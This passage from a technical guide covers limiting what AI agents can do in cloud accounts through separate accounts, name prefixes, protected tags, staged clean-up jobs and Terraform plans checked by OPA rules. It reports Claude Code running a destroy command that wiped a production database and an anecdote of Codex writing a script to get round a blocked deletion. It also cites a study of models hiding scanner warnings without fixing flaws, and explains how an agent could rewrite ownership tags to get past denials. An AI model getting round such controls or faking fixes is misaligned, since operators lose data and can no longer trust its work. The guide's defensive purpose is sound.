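A name prefix usually separates resources more reliably than a tag because nobody can rename a bucket or a function after creating it, while tags are meant to be edited.

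### A separate account

People outside an AWS account have no access to its resources by default. If the photo-site agent has a role only in the test account, it can't delete a production bucket, even if the role allows it to delete every bucket in the test account. PocketOS kept staging and production under one Railway account, so a single token gave access to both.

A separate account also helps to contain costs and quota use. AWS calls an account "the only true way to separate items at a billing level", and it enforces quotas separately for each one. In a shared account, the agent could use up a quota and leave the live site unable to add servers on a busy day. AWS also limits the rate of API requests per account, so an agent stuck in a loop could slow down other people's work. For similar reasons, InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own account, where an organisation policy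 can ban large servers without affecting anyone else.

For early work, AWS distinguishes between sandbox and development accounts. A sandbox account is typically cut off from the company's own services and data and allows the most freedom to experiment, while a development account has limited access to those services and data. The photo-site agent can make thumbnails from sample pictures, so a sandbox is enough. AWS also suggests keeping all public buckets in designated accounts and prohibiting them everywhere else. That rule would prevent the agent from making its bucket public, although its web route could still serve photos to strangers.

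AWS Organizations, the service that manages a group of accounts, is free. The main burden is setting up roles, logs and budgets in each account and closing the account afterwards. The agent should never work in the management account at the top of the group, because organisation policies don't apply there.

Some things still cross the boundary:

- **Domains.** The test route may need an address under the photo site's own domain. If the agent can edit the whole domain's records, it can redirect the live site. The administrator can instead delegate one subdomain to the test account.
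- **Networks.** If someone connects the test account's private network to production, the thumbnail function may be able to reach the production database. AWS's permission rules don't check ordinary network traffic, so only the firewall and the database's password would protect it.
- **Roles and resource policies.** A production role that trusts the test account gives the agent a way in, as does a production bucket whose policy names that account.
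- **Bills.** AWS can combine the bills of all accounts for a single payer. The DN42 agent would have cost just as much in its own account, unless the operator had also set a quota or a spending cap there.

### Accounts that expire

Most abandoned resources stay until somebody deletes them. In June 2026 Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts that work the other way round. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explain that a sign-up page stops an agent working in the background, which may then choose another provider. The new process has four steps:

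1. An agent without a Cloudflare login tries to publish a program with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool. Wrangler prints a message suggesting the `--temporary` option.
2. The agent repeats the command with that option. Wrangler solves a computing puzzle, and Cloudflare creates an account and returns a token and a claim link.
3. The agent can test and republish its work for 60 minutes.
4. If a person opens the link, signs in and completes the claim within that time, they keep the account and everything in it. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes it all.

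The puzzle makes it harder to create accounts in bulk. The example in Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* requires 16 million hash calculations. Each starts from the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single puzzle. Cloudflare also limits how often anyone can create these accounts.

Each account is limited to one database of up to 100 MB, ten message queues, and 1,000 static files of up to 5 MiB each. The photo site's thumbnail function could run in one, but the agent could test only part of its task because the list of supported products doesn't include Cloudflare's storage buckets or scheduled jobs. Cloudflare recommends permanent accounts for production.

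Anyone who has the claim link can take over the account and any data in it. If an agent includes the link in a public bug report, anyone who reads the report can do this.

Withholding a Cloudflare credential no longer prevents an agent from publishing. An agent that can run Wrangler and reach the internet can put any files it has online, and Wrangler prints instructions for doing so. Continuing also counts as accepting Cloudflare's terms, which the user may never have seen. Platforms that create temporary accounts through the API, by contrast, must get the user's acceptance first. An hour online is long enough for strangers to copy private photos, so a developer who wants nothing published has to block the Wrangler command or the agent's network connection.

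Once somebody claims an account, it no longer expires. Ronald Simons, founder of Treenia, argues in InfoQ (2026) that temporary credentials solve the immediate deployment problem but do not settle who will own and be responsible for agent-built infrastructure over time.

### A reserved name prefix

If the agent has to share an account, the administrator can reserve a prefix for it. The earlier example `photo-test-` isn't ideal because colleagues might use it for their own tests. The following AWS policy statement allows the agent to create and change only resources whose names begin with `agent-photo-`:

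```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "s3:CreateBucket",
    "s3:DeleteBucket",
    "lambda:CreateFunction",
    "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode",
    "scheduler:CreateSchedule",
    "scheduler:UpdateSchedule"
  ],
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:s3:::agent-photo-*",
    "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:agent-photo-*",
    "arn:aws:scheduler:eu-west-1:111122223333:schedule/default/agent-photo-*"
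  ]
}
```

The three lines under `Resource` cover the bucket, the function and the nightly job. If the agent tries to update a colleague's function called `invoice-export`, AWS denies the request. Before using the rule, the administrator should check that no existing resource has the prefix, since the agent could immediately change any that did.

An organisation with many agents doesn't need a separate policy for each. An example policy from AWS builds the permitted queue name from a tag on the principal, so a member of the team `qa` can delete only the queue called `qa-queue`. An administrator could use the same technique to give each agent its own prefix.

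#### Resources without usable names

The statement doesn't cover the photo site's web route, because AWS gives each web API a random identifier and policies refer to that identifier, not to the name the agent chose. The same is true of servers, whose name in the web console is only a tag. These resources need tag rules or a separate account.

According to AWS, some operations that list resources can't be limited to particular resources because they return many at once. An agent with permission to list functions can therefore see the names of everyone's functions in the account. AWS's domain registration service doesn't support limits on individual resources at all. An agent allowed to buy one domain can buy any domain, so an AWS policy couldn't prevent a mix-up like the one over superseal.club.

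On Google Cloud, the equivalent rule is a condition on a role:

```
resource.type == "storage.googleapis.com/Bucket" &&
resource.name.startsWith("projects/_/buckets/agent-photo-")
```

Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* lists the services that support name conditions. The list includes Cloud Storage but not Cloud Run or Cloud Scheduler, so this rule could protect the photo site's buckets but not its function or nightly job. Google recommends checking the resource type as well as the name, because a condition on the name alone never grants access to resources that don't supply a name, even if the role covers them.

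Azure groups resources into containers called resource groups. An administrator can give the agent a role on one group, which is usually simpler than relying on names.

#### Names shared with the whole world

By default, bucket names on AWS and Google Cloud are unique across all customers. A bucket's full name on Google Cloud has an underscore where other resources' names have the project, as in the condition above. The AWS line for buckets contains no account number either, so `agent-photo-*` also matches other customers' buckets.

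Suppose a stranger has already created a bucket named `agent-photo-uploads` and set its policy to accept files from anyone. The photo-site agent tries to create a bucket with that name and gets a "bucket already exists" error. If the agent assumes the bucket is left over from an earlier session and uploads photos to it, the stranger receives them. The administrator can prevent this by using the AWS condition key `aws:ResourceAccount` to deny uploads to buckets outside the agent's own account.

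Deleting a bucket can cause the same problem later. Once the name is free, a stranger may be able to register it, and any program that still uses the old address will send its data there. A random suffix makes a name harder to guess and prevents accidental clashes, such as the one that affected Pocwierz's empty bucket, but it doesn't help once the name is known.

### Ownership tags

Tags can cover resources that names can't, if the administrator controls the tags from the moment a resource is created. AWS supports this best for servers, so suppose the photo-site agent needs a small server for a week to process old photos. The policy has to do three things.

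**1. Require the tags in the creation request.** This statement allows the agent to launch a server only with the specified owner, task and expiry date:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:RequestTag/owner": "agent-17",
      "aws:RequestTag/task": "photo-thumbnails",
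      "aws:RequestTag/expires": "2026-12-12"
    },
    "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
      "aws:TagKeys": ["owner", "task", "expires"]
    }
  }
}
```

`aws:RequestTag` checks the tags the agent asks to attach. `aws:TagKeys` checks which keys the request contains, and here it forbids any keys the policy doesn't list. It also prevents confusion between `owner` and `Owner`, which AWS treats as the same key when it reads `aws:RequestTag/owner`, even though one server can have both tags. A second statement, without tag conditions, must allow the launch to use a disk, a network and a system image.

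The administrator must attach the tag requirement to the launch permission. AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon EC2 resources during creation* explains that AWS checks the separate tagging permission, `ec2:CreateTags`, only if the request includes tags. If the conditions were only on that permission, a request with no tags would avoid them.

The policy contains a fixed date because AWS's conditions can't calculate one. ramimac.me's *The state of ABAC on AWS (in 2024)* (2024), a review of tag-based access control, found no way to require a tag whose date is a set time from now. When a program issues the agent's credential, it can calculate the date and write it into the session policy.

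**2. Allow later changes only if the owner matches.** `aws:ResourceTag` checks the tags that a resource already has:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ec2:StopInstances", "ec2:TerminateInstances"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/owner": "agent-17"}
  }
}
```

**3. Stop the agent from editing the tags.** The agent still has to attach tags when it launches the server, so the policy allows `ec2:CreateTags` only as part of a launch:

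```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {"ec2:CreateAction": "RunInstances"}
    }
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {"Null": {"ec2:CreateAction": "true"}}
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "ec2:DeleteTags",
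    "Resource": "*"
  }
]
```

`ec2:CreateAction` names the operation that creates the resource. It is missing from requests to tag an existing server, and the second statement blocks those requests. AWS elsewhere advises administrators to deny both tagging permissions outright. That works for users who only manage existing servers, but it would prevent this agent from launching a server with the required tags.

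The second step gives no protection without the third. Suppose a colleague's database server has the tag `owner=maria`, so AWS refuses to let the agent delete the server. But `ec2:CreateTags` can overwrite existing tags, so the agent could change the owner to `agent-17` and then delete the server, and AWS would allow both requests. The agent might conclude from the access-denied error that the tag is wrong and correct it. It could also keep its own server running indefinitely by changing the expiry date.

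#### Protecting tags across an organisation

Other principals besides the agent can edit tags. AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* describes an organisation policy that protects an ownership tag from everyone except an administrator. AWS designed the policy for teams of people, and it is too loose for agents. A principal whose tag matches the resource's may still edit the other tags, so the policy wouldn't stop an agent from postponing its own expiry date. It also wouldn't stop an agent from claiming a resource that has no owner tag yet.

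The policy also has to protect the tags on roles. If a rule compares a resource's owner with the tag on the agent's role, an agent that can change its role's tag to `maria` gains access to everything Maria owns.

AWS services use different names for the same tagging operation, such as `ec2:CreateTags`, `iam:TagRole` and `rds:AddTagsToResource`, so the policy has to list each name. AWS's sample policy covers four services and used 2,859 of the 5,120 bytes then available.

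#### Where AWS doesn't support tag rules

In 2020, only about 43% of AWS's permissions for creating resources let an administrator restrict the tags on the new resource. By February 2024, about 58% did, according to ramimac.me, but the permission for creating S3 buckets still did not. AWS added tag restrictions for bucket creation in November 2025, according to *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*.

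Support is uneven across the photo site's resources:

| Resource | Tag support on AWS |
|---|---|
| Storage bucket | An administrator can require tags at creation, but they affect later access only after someone turns on tag-based control for that bucket. |
| Compute function | Supported for functions, but not for layers (packages of shared code). |
| Nightly job | AWS attaches tags to a group of schedules, not to one schedule, so a name rule is simpler. |
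| Web route | Supported for the web API. |
| Domain records | Not supported by Route 53, AWS's domain service. |

While the bucket setting is off, a rule that allows access to buckets with a certain tag grants no access, and somebody will soon notice. A rule that denies access to buckets tagged `production` also has no effect, but this may go unnoticed until the agent deletes one of those buckets. The agent shouldn't have permission to change this setting.

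Even where AWS can require tags when a resource is created, it can't always restrict tagging to that moment. Andreas Wittig, quoted on ramimac.me, says that only a few services support this restriction and that AWS's encryption keys, for example, don't. For services without it, a program outside the agent can create the resources, so the agent never needs permission to tag anything.

### Tags on Google Cloud and Azure

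| Step | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require tags at creation | `aws:RequestTag`, `aws:TagKeys` | Mandatory tags | The policy "Require a tag and its value on resources" |
| Limit later changes by owner | `aws:ResourceTag` | `resource.matchTag` in a role's condition | A role on one resource group |
| Protect the tags | Deny tagging permissions outside creation | Withhold the Tag User role | The same policy, which also checks updates |

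Google Cloud has labels and tags. Labels are free text, used mostly for sorting and billing, while an administrator defines the tags and decides who may attach them. Google Cloud's *Manage Cloud Storage resources using custom constraints* recommends basing enforced rules on tags instead of bucket labels.

A principal needs the Tag User role on both a tag's value and the resource to attach or remove the tag, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage tags for VPC resources*. If the agent has that role only on the value `agent-17`, it can't remove `maria` from a colleague's server. This is safer than AWS's general tagging permission, although the agent could still claim an untagged resource by attaching `agent-17` if it has the role on that resource. The administrator has to create each value in advance, which is awkward for expiry dates. A few fixed values, such as `one-day` and `one-week`,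 would avoid this if the clean-up program counts from the resource's creation date.

Google Cloud's *Scope organization policies with tags* says that mandatory tags can govern resources as they are created, but only if the resource accepts tags at creation. Servers and disks do. Google Cloud's *Manage tags for resources* lists images, snapshots, managed groups of servers and most networking resources as exceptions, but Google's newer networking guide says that networks, subnetworks and routes now accept tags at creation.

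Azure's built-in rules, listed in Microsoft's *Assign policy definitions for tag compliance*, can refuse a resource that lacks a tag or has the wrong value for it. They don't work for resource types that don't support tags. Microsoft also shows how to refuse a resource group without a cost-centre tag and then copy that tag from the group to any resource in the group that lacks it. The agent then doesn't have to include the tag in every request.

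### Using the tags afterwards

When several agents share an account, tags can show which agent or task incurred a cost. On AWS, the tags that control access to a bucket can also break down the bill once an administrator activates them for billing. Giving each agent its own account separates their costs without tags.

The owner tag also has to be traceable to a person. `owner=agent-17` identifies the agent that created the server, but that agent may have stopped running months ago. The organisation needs a record of who is responsible for each agent, and has to update it when people leave.

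IT Brew's *How to find and stop cloud-bill 'creep'* describes how often that information is missing. Dave Shanker, a consultant, recalls finding a web content delivery service that nobody at a client company could account for. The client cancelled the contract 45 days later. Shanker advises companies to assign each cost to a part of the business and name someone who can explain any change. Where the risk is low, a company can also turn something off and see whether anyone notices.

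A search for abandoned resources must include untagged ones. AWS's tag policies standardise tag keys and values, but they can't find all untagged resources on their own. According to AWS's *Best practices for using tag policies*, the policies' compliance reports don't list a resource as non-compliant if it has never had a tag, and administrators can still create untagged resources.

The expiry date lets a program find and delete expired resources without relying on a model's judgment of what looks unused. The program should be an ordinary scheduled job with its own role, because the agent's credential will probably have expired before the job runs.

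### When a clean-up job deletes the wrong thing

A clean-up job has wide permission to delete resources and relies on tags to choose which ones. Suppose the developer is in a hurry to launch the photo site and connects the live site to `agent-photo-uploads`, which already works. Nobody changes the bucket's tag, which still has an expiry date of 12 December. On 13 December the job deletes the bucket and every photo that customers have uploaded to it. The name, owner and date were all correct when the agent created the bucket, but its purpose had since changed.

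Simple errors can have the same result. An agent that sets a one-week expiry on 30 December 2026 might write 2026-01-06 instead of 2027-01-06, and the job would delete the resource that night. On Google Cloud, resources inherit tags from their project or folder, so an expiry tag on the wrong folder could mark everything in it for deletion. People and agents can also misidentify what they are cleaning up, as when an agent at DataTalks.Club confused duplicates with production.

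The job can also become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. If an agent has no permission to delete Maria's server but can edit the server's expiry tag, it can get the job to delete the server. The expiry tag therefore needs the same protection as the owner tag.

A safer job would work in stages:

1. It lists resources whose expiry date has passed. If a date is missing or unreadable, it reports the resource to a person and doesn't delete it.
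2. It checks that the name begins with `agent-photo-` and that the audit log shows the agent creating the resource. Someone who edits a tag can't change either of these.
3. It checks for recent use. If people have requested photos from the bucket in the past week, it asks the owner what to do.
4. It disables the resource by stopping the server, switching off the schedule or blocking access to the bucket, and notifies the owner.
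5. It deletes the resource a week later if nobody has objected. If an unusually large number are due on the same night, it deletes none and alerts a person.

In the photo-site example, the first two checks would pass, but the third would show that customers were using the bucket. If it didn't, blocking access would break the live site, and someone would complain while the photos still existed. The job's own role should be limited to the agent's prefix, with an explicit denial for anything the company must not lose. With these precautions, the company pays for an unneeded server's disk for an extra week.

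### Instructions and enforced rules

The cloud provider doesn't enforce naming and tagging rules that appear only in the agent's instructions. If a developer writes "start every name with `agent-photo-` and add an owner tag", the provider will still create a resource when the model omits the tag late in a long session or uses a different name because of instructions on a web page. The mistake causes no error, so it can go unnoticed, and a clean-up job that searches by tag will miss any resource without one.

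If a policy requires the tag, AWS refuses any request without it and returns an error. The agent can then add the tag and try again. Including the requirement in the agent's instructions is still useful because it reduces failed attempts.

Some organisations check tags only after a server is created, using a scheduled program that shuts down untagged servers. An untagged server can then run until the next check, and someone has to maintain the program. AWS describes how Kessel Run, a US Air Force software team, replaced such a program with organisation policies that enforce tags when a server is created.

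## How does a written declaration let others check a change before it happens?

Infrastructure as code lets a person or a program check the whole change before it happens. A tag rule applies to one request at a time, so it gives no warning that an agent is about to build a hundred resources for a job that needs four.

### From declaration to plan

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, works with three descriptions of the same infrastructure: the declaration, the state file and the cloud itself. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how it compares them. With the final step added, the process is:

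1. Terraform reads the declaration.
2. It reads the state file to find out which real resource belongs to each declared one.
3. It asks the cloud provider for the current settings of those resources.
4. It works out the differences and lists them as a plan.
5. If someone approves, it applies the plan by calling the provider's API, and records the results in the state file.

If D is the set of declared resources and S is the set of existing resources in the state file, then:

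create = D − S

delete = S − D

Terraform changes any resource that is in both sets but has the wrong settings.

For the photo site, the agent could write this declaration, using the roles that the administrator made in advance:

```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region = "eu-west-1"
  default_tags {
    tags = { owner = "agent-17" }
  }
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "photos" {
  bucket = "agent-photo-uploads"
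}

resource "aws_lambda_function" "thumb" {
  function_name = "agent-photo-thumb"
  role     = "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-tasks/thumb-function"
  filename = "thumb.zip"
  handler  = "thumb.handler"
  runtime  = "python3.13"
}

resource "aws_scheduler_schedule" "nightly" {
  name                = "agent-photo-nightly"
  schedule_expression = "cron(0 2 * * ? *)"
  flexible_time_window {
    mode = "OFF"
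  }
  target {
    arn      = aws_lambda_function.thumb.arn
    role_arn = "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-tasks/thumb-nightly"
  }
}

resource "aws_apigatewayv2_api" "web" {
  name          = "agent-photo-web"
  protocol_type = "HTTP"
  route_key     = "GET /thumb"
  target        = aws_lambda_function.thumb.arn
}
```

The plan, without the detailed settings, is:

```
# aws_apigatewayv2_api.web will be created
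# aws_lambda_function.thumb will be created
# aws_s3_bucket.photos will be created
# aws_scheduler_schedule.nightly will be created

Plan: 4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

A plan shows what Terraform will do, but not whether the result will work. This declaration omits a fifth resource, the permission that the web route needs on AWS to call the function. Terraform would still create the other four resources, but visitors would get an error. After the agent adds the missing block, the next plan is "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", because the first four are already in the state file. Once the agent has applied that plan, applying the same declaration again changes nothing.

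This check depends on the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of the existing resources and proposes to create everything again. AWS would refuse a second bucket, function or schedule with the same name, but it would create a second web API, because web API names don't have to be unique.

### The DataTalks.Club case

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the courses' entire online platform on 26 February 2026.

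Grigorev was moving a second project's website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on a new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. Grigorev recalls in a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already creating them by the time he realized this, and he stopped it partway.

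He then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including its state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the one for production, and Grigorev didn't notice.

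When the agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates, it proposed running `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". The command deletes every resource recorded in the state file. Running it would have been reasonable with the state file Grigorev thought was in place, and he let the agent go ahead. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the production database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the gateway server that administrators used. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, and its automatic backups disappeared with it.

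Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS engineers found a backup he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* describes the restored state file as outdated. The file was older than the one it replaced, but it still accurately described the production resources, so `terraform destroy` deleted them. If it had listed only resources that no longer existed, the command would have had nothing to delete.

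At least six checks could have prevented the loss or made it smaller:

| Point in the evening | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Grigorev adds the new site to the existing setup. | With a separate state file for each project, destroying one would leave the other alone. |
| He starts work on a new laptop. | If the state file had been in shared storage, as he assumed, Terraform would have found the existing platform. |
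| Terraform plans about a hundred creations. | A rule could reject any plan with more than ten, or the agent could wait for approval. |
| The agent unpacks the archive. | If the agent couldn't write to the state file, it couldn't have replaced it. |
| The agent runs `terraform destroy`. | A saved plan of the deletions would have listed the production database, and a rule against deletions would have rejected it. |
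| AWS receives the request to delete the database. | Deletion protection would have made AWS refuse. |

This account comes from Grigorev himself, but it reflects badly on him and is consistent with how Terraform normally works. He doesn't blame Claude. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, and he has moved the state file to shared storage.

### The power to apply is the power to destroy

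Blocking the `destroy` command would not have been enough. If the agent removes the bucket from the declaration, the bucket is still in S but not in D, and an ordinary `terraform apply` deletes it. Applying an empty declaration deletes everything in the state file.

Small edits can cause deletions too. AWS buckets can't be renamed, so if the agent changes the bucket's name in the declaration, Terraform plans to delete the old bucket and create a new one, which it summarizes as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Scalr's *opa series part 3 how to analyze the json plan* explains that the plan lists such a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so a rule against deletions catches it. AWS would refuse to delete a bucket that still held photos, but the agent could add a setting that makes Terraform empty it first.

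The credential used to apply plans therefore usually has permission to delete resources, and an agent with that credential can delete them without using Terraform. Grigorev relays an anecdote from Twitter in which OpenAI's Codex was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

### Separating the author from the credential

In a safer arrangement, the agent writes the declaration and a separate pipeline applies it. A pipeline is a series of programs that run automatically when someone proposes a change to a code repository.

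1. The agent submits its declaration to the repository. It has no credential that can create, change or delete cloud resources.
2. The pipeline runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan` with a read-only credential and the shared state file. This saves the plan.
3. It converts the plan to JSON, a format that other programs can read, and adds an estimate of the monthly cost.
4. A program checks the plan and the estimate against coded rules. If they fail, the agent gets the error messages and can revise the declaration.
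5. If they pass, and a person approves where the organisation requires it, another stage with permission to make changes runs `terraform apply tfplan`.

The saved file ensures that Terraform applies the plan that passed the checks. If the pipeline planned again at the last step, the new plan could include changes that nobody had reviewed. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. It may not detect a change that someone made directly in the cloud after that, so the delay between checking and applying should be short.

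The agent must not be able to edit the rules or the pipeline's settings. HashiCorp warns that saved plans can contain passwords in readable form, so the agent should get the error messages but not the plan file. Planning can also run code, because a declaration can make Terraform run a program on the pipeline's machine to look up a value. The pipeline should reject such declarations before planning, and the read-only credential limits the damage if it misses one.

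#### A rule in full

The following rule is for Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program that checks structured data against policies. The rule rejects plans that delete resources, include unexpected resource types, omit owner tags or would cost more than $20 a month.

```rego
package agent.plan

allowed := {
  "aws_s3_bucket", "aws_lambda_function", "aws_lambda_permission",
  "aws_scheduler_schedule", "aws_apigatewayv2_api"
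}
no_tags := {"aws_lambda_permission", "aws_scheduler_schedule"}
changes := input.plan.resource_changes

deny contains "no plan found" if {
  not changes
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in changes
  some action in r.change.actions
  not action in {"no-op", "read", "create", "update"}
  msg := sprintf("%s: %s not allowed", [r.address, action])
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in changes
  not r.type in allowed
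  msg := sprintf("%s: type not allowed", [r.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in changes
  not r.type in no_tags
  not r.change.after.tags_all.owner == "agent-17"
  msg := sprintf("%s: owner tag missing or wrong", [r.address])
}

deny contains "cost unknown or above $20 a month" if {
  not input.monthly_cost <= 20
}
```

Each `deny` block adds a message to a list if all its conditions hold, and the plan passes if the list is empty. The photo site's plan passes if its estimated cost is low enough. Both of Grigorev's plans would have failed, the first because it included a database and the second because it consisted of deletions.

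An empty list can also mean that a rule didn't work. If a rule looks for a setting under the wrong name, OPA finds nothing and adds no message, so the plan goes through. HashiCorp's hosted service also treats an empty result as a pass, according to the company's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. The rule above therefore mostly lists what it permits and rejects everything else, including a plan with no cost estimate.

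Some published examples are less strict. The example policy in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial scores each plan and approves it automatically if the score is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch AWS's identity system. It adds 10 points for each server deleted, 100 for each group of automatically scaled servers deleted, and none for any other deletion. Of the resources that Grigorev lists as lost, only the gateway server would have counted, so the policy would have approved the destruction of the platform with a score of 10. The ban on identity changes doesn't work either, because it looks for resources of type `aws_iam`, while Terraform's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. The tutorial is meant to teach the technique, but a hurried administrator might copy the policy as written.

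Rules written by models can have similar gaps. *ARPaCCino* (2025) presents a system that turns plain-language policies into OPA rules. In its example, the system is asked to allow only virtual machines with four cores. The resulting rule checks the main part of the plan but not its modules, which are reusable groups of resources that a declaration can include, so a 64-core machine inside a module would pass. An administrator should test each rule with a plan that it ought to reject.

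Some information isn't in the plan. According to Open Policy Agent, some values don't exist until Terraform applies the plan, such as identifiers the provider assigns. More importantly for the photo site, the plan names the file with the function's code but doesn't show what the code does. A thumbnail function that also sent every photo to a stranger would produce almost the same plan, so someone has to review the code separately.

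### How often do models get declarations right?

Models have improved quickly at writing declarations that work. In 2024, GPT-4 solved 19% of the Terraform tasks in the IaC-Eval benchmark. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) updated that benchmark to 186 AWS tasks and tested each answer in three stages: whether Terraform accepts the declaration as valid, whether Terraform can produce a plan from it, and whether the plan does what the task asked. GPT-5.4 passed all three on its first attempt in 62.4% of tasks. Of its 70 failures, 28 were invalid, 14 produced no plan, and 28 produced a plan that didn't do what the task asked. Terraform itself would catch the first two kinds of failure, but only a rule or a reviewer could catch the third.

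Feedback helps a great deal. The older GPT-4o solved 41.4% of the tasks unaided and 70.4% when it could look up documentation. It reached 84.4% with up to three further attempts after seeing the error messages, and 93.0% when Jouini also showed it the rules used for the third stage. Showing the rules comes close to giving away the answers in a benchmark, but an organisation has no reason to hide its own rules from an agent that is trying to follow them.

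*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain with 100 edits to existing AWS code. The best model succeeded on 34% of the edits on its first attempt, and the best result with a second attempt was 65%. The error messages sometimes contained the expected values, which may have made the second attempt too easy. The models date from early 2025.

*IaC-Guard-V* (2026) cites a finding that the benefit of repeated feedback levels off after about five rounds, and reports the same pattern for its own repairs. A pipeline could therefore stop an agent after five rejected plans and ask a person to review them.

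Newer models do better still, though the evidence is more limited. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for configuring the environments software runs in, Claude Opus 5 solved 14 of 15 tasks in July 2026. The tasks were selected from a larger set, and the checks for two of them later needed correction.

#### Working is not the same as secure

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked seven models to write Terraform declarations for storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. They scanned every valid declaration for security problems with Checkov, which tests for compliance with a long list of policies, and Trivy, for which they counted only problems of at least medium severity. The table shows the results for the three commercial models.

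| Model | Valid declarations | Passed Checkov, detailed security prompt | Passed Trivy, detailed security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |

When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the three models ever passed Checkov. GPT-5.4 passed Trivy less often with the detailed prompt, which named the exact checks, than with general advice. The Checkov results look worse than they are because a single missing log or backup setting counts as a failure.

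People also write insecure declarations, so Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, scanned 634 templates written by people and 1,196 written by models. Shaw compared files of similar size because smaller files have more findings per resource, whoever writes them. The models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written ones. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files with one resource, and was 2.3 for files with three to five, such as the photo site's.

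Part of this gap exists because 52 of the 100 tasks explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. Without those tasks, every model still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human authors. Only 15 tasks left security entirely to the model, which is too few to show how it behaves by default. The human templates also came from public repositories of reference and production-style infrastructure, which may be tidier than what a busy developer writes.

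A model asked to fix a scanner's warning can remove the warning without fixing the problem. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave a small Gemini model 96 flawed declarations, each with one warning to fix. It removed the warning in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of the repaired declarations produced a valid plan and only 10.4% passed the full scan. Of the 14 repairs to real-world code that reached the last stage of testing, human reviewers judged that 10 still had the original flaw. In some of these, the model had rearranged a permission policy so that the scanner no longer detected an unlimited grant. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", but they didn't test whether the model intended to deceive. The models were old and got one attempt, so failure rates are probably lower now. An agent that keeps revising its code until it passes a rule could still produce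 the same kind of fix, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits in the provider's own policies as well.

### The case for calling the cloud directly

Declarations are less reliable for some kinds of work. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Azure, the Terraform agent created servers reliably but succeeded in only 33% of updates, against 67% for the command-line agent, and 40% of monitoring tasks, against 80%. Updates failed partly because the Terraform state didn't fit in the model's memory, which is less of a problem for current models. The limitation in monitoring is more fundamental, since Terraform is designed to change infrastructure, not to report how busy a server is.

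Human engineers also bypass declarations, often for good reasons. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers do so to fix an outage quickly, try out several settings, or turn on extra logging while debugging. Writing, checking and applying a new declaration for each experiment would take far longer than running one command.

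If someone changes a resource without updating the declaration, the two no longer match, a problem known as drift. Suppose a traffic spike overwhelms the photo site's thumbnail function, and an engineer doubles its memory in the web console. If the declaration still sets the old amount, the agent's next plan will include changing it back. Even if the agent meant only to add a tag, a reviewer who doesn't know about the spike may approve both changes. If the engineer had created a second function instead, Terraform's plan wouldn't show it, because it wouldn't be in the state file. According to *RIVA* (2026), drift can also begin during creation, when a fault in the tool or the provider's API causes a setting to be left out without an error.

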